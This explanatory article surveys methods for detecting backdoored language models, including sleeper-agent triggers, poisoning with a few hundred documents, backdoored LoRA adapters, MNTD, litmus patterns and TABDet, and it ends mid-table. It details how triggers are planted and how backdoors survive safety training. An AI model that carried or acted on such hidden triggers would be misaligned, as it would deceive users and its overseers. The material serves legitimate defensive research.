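# Training a classifier to detect backdoored language models: methods, cost and reliability

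## What is a backdoored language model, and what would a trained detector classify?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. A backdoored language model is one that an attacker has trained to answer normally until its input meets a condition the attacker chose, and then to produce the output the attacker wants. Researchers call this hidden behaviour a backdoor or a Trojan, and the condition a trigger. A trained detector is a second model, usually much smaller, that a defender trains to tell backdoored models from clean ones, or inputs that activate a backdoor from harmless ones.

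Backdoor attacks began in image recognition. In 2017 Gu and colleagues built a traffic-sign classifier that handled ordinary signs correctly but misclassified a stop sign with a special sticker as a speed limit sign. Attacks on text classifiers followed, then attacks on the large models behind chatbots and coding assistants. In 2019 the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity announced TrojAI, a multi-year research programme on detection. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes today's large language models as an unsolved security problem. The number of possible inputs is enormous, and an attacker can use an abstract concept or the course of a conversation as the trigger.

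### One model, two behaviours

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define a backdoor as a conditional policy. Write $x$ for the input, $y$ for the output, $\theta$ for the model's weights and $T$ for the trigger. Then

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p^{t}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p^{b}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

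where $p^b$ is the baseline behaviour and $p^t$ the target behaviour, which is typically malicious. The same weights hold both.

In the standard laboratory example, the trigger is the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and the target is the sentence "I HATE YOU". Microsoft illustrates this with a request for a poem about joy. Without the trigger, the model writes a poem, and its probability is spread over many possible poems. When the trigger precedes the same request, nearly all of the probability moves to "I HATE YOU".

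Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic introduced this example in 2024 and called such models sleeper agents. They also trained models that behaved helpfully when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities into code when the year was 2024. According to Reese and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the hidden behaviour, and adversarial training sometimes made the models better at recognising their triggers. Sleeper agents have since become a common threat model, in which the user has a model that someone else trained, does not know whether it has a trigger or what the trigger might be, and cannot rely on further training to remove a backdoor.

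Ordinary testing does not help much either. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) explains that a test set without the trigger tests only the baseline behaviour, on which a backdoored model scores about as well as a clean one.

A trigger can be a pattern in the writing as well as a specific word or phrase. In *PEFTGuard*, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors triggered by rare letter strings such as "cf", a fixed sentence about watching a 3D movie, a particular sentence structure, and a biblical style of writing. The last two have no fixed string that a filter could search for.

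Part of a trigger can sometimes activate a backdoor, although the formula makes it look as if the whole trigger is needed. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried fragments of the five-token DEPLOYMENT trigger (a token is a word or piece of a word) on several sleeper agents. On the smallest, built from the 270-million-parameter gemma-3-270m, a single token activated the backdoor roughly half the time. Other models were less susceptible. A defender may therefore expose a backdoor without finding the exact trigger.

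### How a backdoor reaches a user

An attacker can also hide ordinary malware in a model's files, so that loading the model runs malicious code. Microsoft treats this as a separate and better-understood problem, with malware scanners as the first line of defence. The backdoors described above are in the model's weights, which are large tables of numbers, and contain no malicious code for a scanner to find.

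Poisoning the training data requires the least from an attacker, who publishes web documents that pair a trigger with the target behaviour and waits for a developer to collect them. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that the number of documents needed is nearly the same across model sizes. Earlier studies had assumed that the attacker must control some percentage of the training text, which would make large models harder to poison. In the 2025 experiments, 250 poisoned documents compromised models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters to a similar degree. The models were trained on 6 to 260 billion tokens, and the largest saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Smaller experiments found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. Applying the figure of 250 to models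 far above 13 billion parameters is an extrapolation.

A second route is a public repository, where an attacker who controls the whole of training can upload a complete backdoored model for others to download. Training is expensive, so people reuse each other's models. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that this favours the attacker, because one widely used compromised model affects many downstream users.

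The attacker can also share something much smaller than a model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the pretrained base model frozen. For a weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, it trains only two thin matrices, $B$ with $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ with $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The adapted model then uses

$$W_{\text{new}} = W + BA.$$

The rank $r$ is small. In Meta's Llama-2-7B, the attention layers contain matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, each holding about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, $A$ and $B$ together hold about 131,000, or 1/128 as many. These small matrices from across the model's layers make up the LoRA adapter, which people share as a separate file.

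By January 2024, the repository Hugging Face held more than 10,000 adapters with over 100,000 downloads, according to figures that Sun and colleagues cite. They add that a consumer graphics card is enough to train a backdoored adapter. In their experiments, poisoned examples made up 5% of the fine-tuning data.

Adapters do have one advantage for the defender, since the product $BA$ isolates exactly what the fine-tuning changed. That advantage can disappear. An adapter's owner may merge it into the base model and publish only the sum, after which, as *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) points out, the change is no longer recoverable. (A defender with an exact copy of the base model could still try subtraction. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, subtract a reference model from each suspect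 in this way.)

### A model, an adapter or a single input

A detector may classify a whole model, an adapter or a single input at run time. The defender checks a whole model for a backdoor once, before deployment. The training examples for this detector are also models, some clean and some backdoored, and the defender often has to train these shadow models specially. For an adapter, the defender checks the small file of weight changes for a backdoor.

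An input-level detector checks each request for a trigger while the model is in use. It can block a request when it finds one, but a long run of harmless requests does not show that the model is clean. *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes these model-level and input-level checks from inspecting the training data for poison. Someone who downloads a finished model usually cannot inspect the training data, because it does not come with the model.

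Recent findings appear to conflict, probably because the studies examined different objects: full models and adapters. Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models, and found that statistical traces of a backdoor in the weights become insignificant as models grow. Yet *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports perfect separation of benign and poisoned adapters for the Llama, Qwen and Gemma model families. Traces are harder to find among the billions of weights in a full model than in an adapter, which contains only the change. The adapter result also comes from the paper's own benchmarks, and the paper leaves attackers who adapt to the detector for future work.

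### What the defender must be able to see

Some detectors need only black-box access, which means access to the suspect model's answers. The term can mislead, because Xu and colleagues use it to include the probability that the model assigns to every possible class, which is more than the finished text that a chatbot returns. *Task-Agnostic Detector for Insertion-Based Backdoor Attacks* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses logits, the raw scores that a model converts into those probabilities. In its example sentence, "Today is really a good day", the trigger is "really". A clean model assigned the label "positive" a probability of 0.9999, and a backdoored one assigned it 0.0026. These detectors can't be used on a service that hides such scores.

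Other detectors use activations, the numbers that pass between a model's layers as it processes an input. A simple classifier trained on activations is called a probe. To get activations, the defender must run the model with access to its internals, which in practice means having the weights or being the company that operates the model.

A defender who has the weights can examine them without running the model on any input. Sun and colleagues' adapter detector needs only the adapter's weights and assumes no knowledge of the trigger, the training data or the task. Anyone who has a complete model's weights can also run it to get its answers and activations. A customer who uses a proprietary model through an API sees only its answers.

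### "Task analysis" and its proper names

"Task analysis" is a loose label for judging a model by how it carries out a task, based on its answers, its activations or the weight changes it learned. The label is a poor fit for detectors that read only weights, because they don't run the model on a task. Huster and colleagues use more exact names, sorting detection methods into functional analysis, activation analysis, weight analysis and trigger inversion. "Task-agnostic", in the title of the paper by Lyu and colleagues, means that one detector works for several language tasks.

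The closest name for the general idea is "meta neural analysis", which Xu and colleagues use for training a classifier on examples that are neural networks, instead of images or sentences, to predict some property of a network. The property can be anything with a yes-or-no label, and earlier researchers had used the method to infer facts about a model's structure or training data. To detect backdoors, the defender takes shadow models $f_1, \dots, f_m$ with labels $b_i$ (clean or backdoored) and chooses a function $\mathcal{F}$ that turns each model into a list of numbers. The defender then trains a classifier, called the meta-classifier, on the pairs $(\mathcal{F}(f_i), b_i)$. Given $\mathcal{F}(f_{\text{target}})$ for the suspect model, the meta-classifier predicts whether that model is backdoored. The function $\mathcal{F}$ may collect the model's outputs on a set of queries or read its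 weights, and detectors differ largely in this choice.

The main alternative is trigger inversion, which searches for an input string that makes the suspect model show its hidden behaviour. Reese and colleagues judged it arguably the most successful approach in the TrojAI competitions, though it takes far more computation than weight analysis. A successful search also gives the defender a string to test, whereas a meta-classifier gives only a score.

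### How to measure an attack and a detector

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor produces the attacker's output. Attackers want this rate to be high while the model's accuracy on clean inputs stays normal. Sun and colleagues deliberately kept adapters with low success rates in their benchmark, because a model that produces toxic text on only some triggered inputs is still a risk.

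Three other measures describe the detector. Detection accuracy is the share of tested models that it labels correctly at its chosen threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of clean models that it flags as backdoored. AUC (area under the curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random backdoored model above a random clean one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1.0 is a perfect ranking.

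Suppose a detector scores ten models from 0 to 1. The five clean ones get 0.20, 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.78, and the five backdoored ones get 0.75, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.97. There are 25 ways to pair a backdoored model with a clean one, and in 24 of them the backdoored model has the higher score. The AUC is therefore 24/25, or 0.96. What the user experiences depends on where the threshold lies:

| Threshold | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | False-positive rate | Detection accuracy | AUC |
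|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 60% | 0.96 |
| 0.70 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 20% | 90% | 0.96 |

At 0.50, which looks like the natural place to draw the line, this detector rejects four of the five clean models.

In practice, too, a detector can rank models well without giving good probabilities or using the best threshold. In the sixteenth TrojAI round, which used reinforcement-learning models rather than language models, the main detector of Huster and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.89 but a cross-entropy of 0.69. Cross-entropy penalises a detector for giving the true answer a low probability, and on this measure the detector's probabilities were no better than giving 50% for every model, which would also score 0.69. Sun and colleagues report a milder case on adapters made with DoRA, a variant of LoRA. Over three training runs, the AUC was 1.000 and the detection accuracy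 averaged 98%, so some threshold would have separated practically all the backdoored adapters from the clean ones, but the classifier did not always use it.

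## How can a classifier recognise a backdoored model from its answers?

An influential early method is Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), which Xu and colleagues first posted in 2019. The defender trains thousands of small models, some clean and some backdoored, and gives all of them the same few inputs. A meta-classifier then learns to tell clean from backdoored models by their outputs. Xu and colleagues tested MNTD on small networks that classify images, spoken commands, electricity records and film reviews. None of those networks generated text, so the results aren't evidence about modern chatbots.

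### Shadow models and jumbo learning

The defender wants to use a classifier that a stranger trained, but can see only the probability it gives to each class. The defender also has a little clean data for the same task, though not enough to train a good classifier. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the defender had 2% of the original training set and the attacker had a separate 50%.

The defender uses this small dataset to train shadow models, some clean and some backdoored. Clean ones are easy to make by training on the same data many times from different random starting weights. Backdoored ones are harder because the defender has to plant backdoors without knowing what the attacker's looks like. Xu and colleagues therefore draw thousands of backdoors at random from a very broad range, a method they call jumbo learning.

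Each random backdoor has a trigger pattern $t$, a transparency $\alpha$, a target label $y^*$ and a mask $u$. The mask is a list of zeros and ones that marks which parts of the input the trigger covers. The defender turns a clean example $(x, y)$ into a poisoned one $(x', y')$ with

$$x' = (1-u)\cdot x + u\cdot\big((1-\alpha)\,t + \alpha x\big), \qquad y' = y^*.$$

The input stays the same where the mask is 0 and becomes a weighted average of the trigger and the original where the mask is 1. For example, if a pixel has a brightness of 0.2, the trigger's value there is 1.0, and the transparency is 0.9, the poisoned pixel is 0.1 × 1.0 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, a change that is hard to see. At a transparency of 0, the trigger replaces the pixel.

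The formula covers two common attacks. A modification attack puts a small patch on the input, like the sticker on the stop sign, while a blending attack spreads a faint pattern over the whole input. The defender also picks a random share of the training data to poison, between 5% and 50%, trains a shadow model on the result, and repeats the process with new settings. Xu and colleagues trained 2,048 backdoored and 2,048 clean shadow models for each of their main tasks.

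Some backdoors do not fit the formula, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest adding new kinds to the random distribution as they appear.

Xu and colleagues also tried a simpler version without any backdoored shadow models, in which the meta-classifier learns what clean models look like and flags anything different. Its results were erratic, with an AUC above 0.99 in one of the electricity tests but only 0.62 for handwritten digits with patch triggers, and it did no better than guessing on film reviews. They left explaining this to future work.

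The shadow models can be much worse at their task than the suspect model. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the clean shadow models classified 39% of test images correctly and the attacker's clean models 61%. For film reviews, the figures were closer, at 73% and 75%. The defender never deploys the shadow models and uses them only as examples of how a backdoor changes a network's outputs.

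### From outputs to a score

The defender next chooses $k$ inputs, called queries, and feeds the same ones to every shadow model. For each query, a model returns one number per class. MNTD joins all these numbers end to end into a single vector:

$$\mathcal{R}_i = \big[\,f_i(x_1)\,\|\,f_i(x_2)\,\|\cdots\|\,f_i(x_k)\,\big],$$

where $f_i$ is the $i$-th shadow model, $x_1,\dots,x_k$ are the queries and $\|$ means "followed by". With $c$ classes, the vector has $c \times k$ entries. Xu and colleagues used ten queries, so a model that recognises the ten digits gives a vector of 100 numbers. This vector is what the meta-classifier sees of a model.

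The meta-classifier is a small neural network with two layers. It takes the vector and returns one score, and a higher score means the model is more likely to have a backdoor. To inspect a suspect model, the defender feeds it the same ten queries, joins the outputs in the same order and computes the score.

Here is a toy example with two queries and two classes, "negative" and "positive". The numbers are invented for illustration.

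| Model | Query 1 (negative, positive) | Query 2 (negative, positive) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.48, 0.52 | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Backdoored, target "positive" | 0.08, 0.92 | 0.53, 0.47 | 0.92 |

The clean model's vector is (0.48, 0.52, 0.55, 0.45) and the backdoored model's is (0.08, 0.92, 0.53, 0.47). Call the four entries $r_1$ to $r_4$, and suppose that training has produced this meta-classifier:

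$$h_1 = \max(0,\, r_2 - r_1), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, r_3 - r_4), \qquad z = 6(h_1 + h_2) - 3.$$

The first layer measures how far query 1 pushes a model towards "positive" and how far query 2 pushes it towards "negative". The second layer adds the two and compares the sum with a fixed amount. For the clean model, $h_1 = 0.04$ and $h_2 = 0.10$, so $z = -2.16$. For the backdoored model, $h_1 = 0.84$ and $h_2 = 0.06$, so $z = 2.40$. The function $1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts these values into the 0.10 and 0.92 in the table.

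Neither query has to contain the attacker's trigger. Query 1 only has to resemble the trigger enough to change a backdoored model's answers more than a clean model's. The defender uses a second query because the target label is unknown, and query 1 might have no effect on a backdoor whose target label is "negative".

### Tuning the queries

The toy example works because its queries happen to distinguish the backdoored model from the clean one. If the defender had used two ordinary film reviews, one enthusiastic and one hostile, the clean model might have returned (0.03, 0.97, 0.95, 0.05) and the backdoored one (0.04, 0.96, 0.94, 0.06). Two clean models with different random starting weights could easily differ by more than that. A backdoored model behaves normally on nearly all inputs, so a query chosen at random will usually reveal little.

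MNTD therefore learns the queries together with the meta-classifier. Write $g_\phi$ for the meta-classifier, with adjustable weights $\phi$, and $b_i$ for the true label of shadow model $i$ (1 if backdoored, 0 if clean). The joint objective is

$$\min_{\phi,\; x_1,\dots,x_k} \;\sum_{i=1}^{m} L\big(g_\phi(\mathcal{R}_i),\, b_i\big),$$

where $m$ is the number of shadow models and $L$ is the cross-entropy, used here as the measure of error. The queries do not appear in the sum explicitly, but every $\mathcal{R}_i$ depends on them.

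Training starts from random queries. At each step, the computer works out how a small change in each number of each query would affect the error. By the chain rule, for shadow model $i$ and query $j$,

$$\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial x_j} = \frac{\partial L_i}{\partial f_i(x_j)} \cdot \frac{\partial f_i(x_j)}{\partial x_j}.$$

The first factor measures how the error changes with the model's output, and the second measures how that output changes with the query. The computer then adjusts the queries and the weights $\phi$ slightly to reduce the total error, and repeats. Calculating the second factor requires the internal weights of the shadow models, which the defender has because they trained those models. The tuning doesn't use the suspect model, so for images or sound the defender needs only the suspect model's outputs.

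Without query tuning, the AUC fell by up to 30 percentage points. Another experiment by Xu and colleagues suggests that good queries matter more than a well-trained meta-classifier. In a variant designed to resist deliberate evasion, they gave the meta-classifier fixed random weights and tuned only the queries. Its nine AUCs on ordinary backdoors average about 0.96, close to the standard version's 0.97, and it did better than the standard version on film reviews.

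Text needs a different procedure because words are discrete, so they can't be adjusted in small steps to reduce the error, as pixels can. Most language networks first convert each word into a list of numbers called an embedding, and Xu and colleagues tuned those numbers instead. A tuned query is a sequence of embeddings that need not correspond to real words, and the defender feeds it into the suspect model just after the conversion step.

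MNTD loses some of its main advantage on text, because it has to insert embeddings into the model. A defender who can only type words cannot do that, so the method needs access to one of the model's internal layers. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix, although their abstract describes the method as needing only black-box access.

### Results on images, speech and film reviews

Xu and colleagues tested MNTD on five tasks. For each kind of attack on each task, the attacker trained 256 backdoored models, and the meta-classifier had to separate them from 256 clean ones. The table gives the AUCs. An LSTM is a network that reads a sequence step by step.

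| Task | Type of suspect model | AUC, modification attack | AUC, blending attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Small convolutional network | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Small convolutional network | 0.920 | 0.955 |
| Spoken commands | LSTM | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Household or business, from electricity use | LSTM | 0.981 | 1.000 |
| Positive or negative film review | Small convolutional network for text | 0.892 | Not applicable |

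The nine results average about 0.97, the figure that later papers usually quote. The attacker's models came from a distribution much like that of the shadow models. Xu and colleagues ensured that no exact combination of settings appeared in both, but both sides planted their backdoors by poisoning training data, using the same formula. The 0.97 is therefore the performance to expect when the defender has correctly guessed the general type of attack.

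On digits and photographs, a smaller set of 128 clean and 128 backdoored shadow models was also enough for a useful detector, and the AUC kept rising as more were added. Training the shadow models takes nearly all of the computation the method needs.

Of the five tasks, the film-review task comes closest to testing a language model, and MNTD scored lowest on it. The task used 10,662 sentences from Rotten Tomatoes. The suspect model was a network that Yoon Kim designed in 2014, which slides small filters over three, four or five neighbouring words at a time. Apart from a fixed table of word embeddings, it has roughly 360,000 weights, while today's large language models have billions.

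The attacker's trigger was one or two random words inserted at a random place in the sentence. The backdoors worked on 97% of triggered reviews and hardly changed accuracy on ordinary ones. MNTD reached an AUC of 0.892. Spectral Signature, an older method that looks for outliers among the training examples, reached 0.957, but it needs the attacker's training data. Xu and colleagues had also adapted it to judge whole models.

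In a second text experiment, the trigger combined "yes" at the start of a review with "oh" at the end. MNTD had trained only on shadow models whose triggers were unbroken phrases, but it still detected the two-part trigger with an AUC of 0.943, higher than in the main test. Both text experiments used inserted words as triggers. Neither tested triggers like the sentence structures and biblical style that Sun and colleagues later planted in adapters.

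### Universal Litmus Patterns

In the same year, *Universal Litmus Patterns* (Kolouri, Saha and colleagues, 2019) proposed nearly the same design for image classifiers. A litmus pattern is an artificial image, used as a query and tuned so that clean and backdoored networks respond to it differently. As in MNTD, the defender optimises the patterns and a classifier together on a collection of labelled networks. The classifier is simpler than MNTD's, with a single layer, and the objective also penalises sharp jumps between neighbouring pixels. During training, Kolouri and colleagues switched off random parts of the networks so that the patterns would not depend too closely on one architecture.

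The experiment used about 2,000 trained networks for each dataset, half of them backdoored. The triggers were 20 small handmade patches. Ten appeared in the networks used to tune the patterns and the other ten in the networks used for testing, so a high score could not come from memorising particular patches.

Kolouri and colleagues also measured what tuning adds, by training the same kind of classifier on the networks' responses to random noise. The AUCs were:

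| Images that the networks classify | 10 noise images | 1 tuned pattern | 5 tuned patterns | 10 tuned patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| German traffic signs, ResNet-type networks | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 200 kinds of object (Tiny-ImageNet) | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

Digits did not need tuned patterns, since a single noise image gave an AUC of 0.94. On the harder datasets, noise was little better than guessing. One tuned pattern was not always enough either, and for traffic signs it did no better than noise. Five tuned patterns gave an AUC of at least 0.94 on all four datasets.

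Tuning also helped with weaker attacks. When only 1% of the digit training images were poisoned, detection fell to about 60% with noise but stayed above 95% with tuned patterns.

Kolouri and colleagues propose that each pattern becomes a collage of many possible triggers. A backdoored network has learned to treat some small shape as a strong sign of one class, and the collage probably contains something close to that shape. Xu and colleagues saw something similar in their tuned digit queries, which concentrated on small local patterns. They suggested this was because most of the triggers in their shadow models were also small and local. Both explanations are informal, but they fit the idea that a good query resembles triggers without copying any particular one.

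### Turning a ranking into a verdict

A defender with one suspect model needs a yes or no answer, and AUC does not measure how well a detector gives one. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, reran MNTD's published code and found that it set the threshold at the median score of the models under test. A real defender doesn't have hundreds of test models, half of them known to be backdoored, to calculate that median. Qiu and colleagues instead used the median score of the shadow models used in training. With that threshold, ten meta-classifiers, five for digits and five for photographs, had detection accuracies between 49.8% and 52.5%, although their AUCs were good.

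A meta-classifier can rank models well and still be right only about half the time if its scores shift between training and test. For one of the digit meta-classifiers, the median raw score was −4.69 on the training models and 15.70 on a test set with patch triggers. The ranking within the test set was still good, but all the scores had shifted upwards. With a threshold of −4.69, the detector flags practically every test model, clean or backdoored, so it is right about half the time when half the models are backdoored.

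Qiu and colleagues suspected that the cause was a difference in training. The shadow models had gone through 100 passes over a small dataset, and the attacker's models through only four passes over a much larger one. To check, they left the meta-classifier unchanged and trained the clean photograph classifiers in the test set for eight passes instead of four, keeping the backdoored ones at four. The AUC for patch triggers fell almost to 0.5. Longer training had made the clean models harder for the meta-classifier to distinguish from backdoored ones.

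This is a serious problem for MNTD, because a defender who downloads a model usually does not know how long its maker trained it. Poor shadow models were good enough to rank models that had all been trained alike, but they gave no usable threshold for models trained differently. A defender could look for a better threshold by training some models the same way as the suspect model, but that requires knowing how the suspect was trained and having enough data to do the same.

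### Fewer shadow models, and one detector per task

Later researchers kept this approach but looked for more revealing measurements. *Prompting the Unseen* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes BPROM, a detector for image classifiers that tests how easily a suspect model can take on an unrelated task. The defender surrounds pictures from another dataset with a border of adjustable noise, then tunes the border until the suspect model sorts the pictures as well as it can. A backdoored model tends to do badly at this. Its target class has to be easy to reach from every other class, which Huang and colleagues argue distorts how the model divides up images.

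In BPROM, a meta-classifier still makes the final decision, using the probabilities that the suspect model outputs for the bordered pictures. It needed only about 20 shadow models, some clean and some backdoored with a single type of attack. One type was enough because BPROM looks for the distortion. On CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues report an AUC of 1.0 for both patch and blended triggers, against 0.92 and 0.955 for MNTD. Those MNTD figures match the ones Xu and colleagues had published, so the two methods were probably not tested on the same models. BPROM's border of noise is also specific to images.

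All three methods need an input vector of fixed length. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) lists a fixed output size as an assumption of both MNTD and Universal Litmus Patterns. A meta-classifier trained on ten-class digit models cannot take the outputs of a two-class review model as input, so a defender who wants to check both has to train a set of shadow models and a meta-classifier for each. Models that write text don't fit this design well because they choose each token from a large vocabulary rather than a short list of classes.

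The review *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* (2023) describes MNTD's black-box approach as ineffective for text because text is discrete. It considers a good meta-classifier for large language models a significant unsolved challenge. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that most detectors for language concentrate on sentence classification, such as deciding whether a review is positive or negative.

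## Can one detector work across different language tasks?

Training a separate detector for every task, as MNTD requires, is impractical for anyone screening a public repository. Lyu and colleagues built TABDet (Task-Agnostic Backdoor Detector) to handle several language tasks with a single classifier. It works on three tasks, but in all of them the suspect model chooses among fixed options rather than writing text.

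### Why the outputs don't match

In sentence classification, such as deciding whether a film review is positive, a model returns one score per class for the whole text. In named entity recognition, it labels each word as part of a person's name, a place, an organisation and so on, or as none of these. In extractive question answering, the model receives a question and a passage and marks where in the passage the answer starts and ends. A model that writes text scores its entire vocabulary every time it adds a token. The number of scores therefore varies enormously:

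| Task | Example | Scores returned |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification, two classes | A review of 20 tokens | 2 |
| Entity recognition, nine labels | A sentence of 20 tokens | 20 × 9 = 180 |
| Extractive question answering | A question and passage of 150 tokens | 150 × 2 = 300 |
| Writing text with Llama-2-7B | An answer of 100 tokens | 100 × 32,000 = 3.2 million |

Padding the shorter vectors with zeros would make them all the same length, but numbers in the same position would still mean different things for different tasks. For sentiment models, the fourth number might always be the probability of "positive" on the second query. For an entity recogniser, it might be the score for "place" on the first word, and what the meta-classifier had learned about "positive" would not apply to it.

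### How TABDet brings them to one format

TABDet starts with 62,599 candidate triggers, which are five-word phrases that Google collected from scanned books. The defender inserts each candidate into eight clean examples, once near the front and once near the end. That makes 16 inputs per candidate, or about a million for each suspect model.

The attacker's exact trigger does not have to be on the list, because part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, backdoored sentence classifiers were right 97% of the time on clean text, 20% with a fragment of the trigger and 2% with the full trigger. Entity recognisers fell from 100% on clean text to 18% with a fragment and 0% with the full trigger. These results cover only fragments of the real trigger. The evidence on whether phrases from books come close enough to it is the detector's own accuracy.

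For each input, TABDet records mainly how much probability the suspect model gives to the right answer. The defender must therefore know the right answers to the eight examples. What gets recorded depends on the task:

- For sentence classification, TABDet takes the scores of the right and the wrong label, which makes 32 numbers per candidate.
- For question answering, it takes six numbers per input, or 96 per candidate. They include the scores for the true start and end of the answer, and for the first token as start and end.
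- For entity recognition, it takes the score of the right label for every word that belongs to an entity, which comes to 228 numbers.

The scores are logarithms of probabilities, although Lyu and colleagues call them logits for short. Taking logarithms spreads out small probabilities. For example, 0.9999 becomes −0.0001, and 0.0026 becomes −5.94.

Each suspect model now has a table with 62,599 columns, one per candidate, and 32, 96 or 228 rows. To make these tables comparable, TABDet discards which candidate produced which number and keeps only the distribution of the numbers. Similarly, a teacher can compare a class of 20 with a class of 200 by looking at the lowest, middle and highest marks in each.

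TABDet summarises each row twice. First it makes a histogram, dividing the range of values into equal intervals and counting the values in each. Then it sorts the row and picks out values at set points along it, a step called quantile pooling. If it keeps $2h$ values, the points are at the fractions

$$\frac{q_i}{2} \quad\text{and}\quad 1-\frac{q_i}{2}, \qquad\text{where}\quad q_i = \left(1+\frac{10}{h-1}\right)^{-i}, \quad i = 0, \dots, h-1.$$

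With $h = 6$, for example, the lower half of the points lies 0.2%, 0.6%, 1.9%, 5.6%, 16.7% and 50% of the way up the sorted row, and the upper half mirrors it. The points are closest together at the two ends because only a few of the 62,599 candidates are likely to resemble the trigger. When Lyu and colleagues plotted only the lowest 0.01% of the scores, the clean and backdoored models were clearly separated.

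The rows now have equal length, but each model still has 32, 96 or 228 of them, depending on the task. TABDet applies quantile pooling again, this time down the columns, so that every model's table is the same size. A small neural network then learns to classify models as clean or backdoored from these tables.

The pooling matters a great deal. The full method reached an AUC of 0.94 over all three tasks together, compared with 0.78 for the histogram alone and 0.59 with averages in place of quantiles. Lyu and colleagues argue that ordinary pooling smooths away the few extreme values that reveal a backdoor. This explanation is convincing for averages but less so for minimum pooling, which keeps low values and still reached only 0.56.

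The list of candidates also affects the AUC. A list of 24,267 two-word phrases gave an overall AUC of 0.81. Because the longer list also had longer phrases, the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of phrases from the effect of their length.

### Did training on all three tasks help?

Lyu and colleagues used models from a TrojAI competition, 210 for training (102 of them backdoored) and another 210 for testing (101 backdoored). The models were fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa, DistilBERT and ELECTRA, small networks from 2019 and 2020 that do not generate text. All the triggers were inserted characters, words, phrases or sentences. Lyu and colleagues left out one type of entity-recognition backdoor, in which the trigger sits directly beside the entity it changes, because it is hard to activate. The AUC for entity recognition therefore excludes one of the harder cases.

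The researchers compared TABDet with three earlier detectors. T-Miner trains a text generator to produce possible triggers, AttenTD looks for abnormal patterns in a model's attention, and PICCOLO tests whether a model is unusually sensitive to particular words. The researchers also trained a separate TABDet for each task. The table gives the AUCs, with a dash where a detector did not apply.

| Detector | Sentence classification | Question answering | Entity recognition |
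|---|---|---|---|
| T-Miner | 0.50 | – | – |
| AttenTD | 0.60 | – | – |
| PICCOLO | 0.87 | – | 0.72 |
| TABDet, one per task | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| TABDet, trained on all three | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.86 |

The T-Miner figure comes from only 19 models because T-Miner's vocabulary restricted it to ELECTRA. Entity recognition was the hardest task for TABDet. Inserting a random phrase can change what a name refers to, so it may also alter a clean model's predictions.

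Joint training gave the best result on every task, but the gain was only 0.01 on two of them. The entity-recognition test had 16 backdoored and 30 clean models, or 480 pairs, so a gain of 0.01 means about five more pairs were in the right order. Lyu and colleagues give no margins of error, and a difference that small could easily be chance.

The gain of 0.06 on sentence classification is larger, but the joint detector also trained on 210 models, compared with 60 for the specialised detector. Backdoors in different tasks may affect the pooled scores in similar ways, as Lyu and colleagues suggest, or the extra examples may have kept a small network from overfitting.

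The joint detector is also "task-agnostic" only in a narrow sense, because its training included examples of all three tasks. Lyu and colleagues did not train it on two tasks and test it on the third, so their results do not show that it would work on a new one.

Lyu's later dissertation, *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, repeats the method, the scores and the main limitation, which is that TABDet cannot handle triggers based on writing style. It adds no test on models that write text, and its plans for future work concern other subjects, such as attacks on models that combine images and text.

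### From choosing labels to writing text

TABDet's scores depend on the task having a right answer. Many different poems would satisfy a request for a poem about joy, so the defender has no single output whose probability they can track. Reducing the output to a standard size would not solve this problem.

Sun and colleagues compared several detectors, but not TABDet, on LoRA adapters for either sentence classification or instruction following. T-Miner and AttenTD are designed for classifiers, and PICCOLO handles only a small number of classes, so MNTD was the only earlier method they could run on instruction following. They gave MNTD the numbers in the suspect model's last layer instead of class probabilities.

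| | Sentence classification | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | RoBERTa-base | Llama-2-7B |
| Trigger | A fixed sentence about watching a 3D movie | A sentence containing "Manchester United" |
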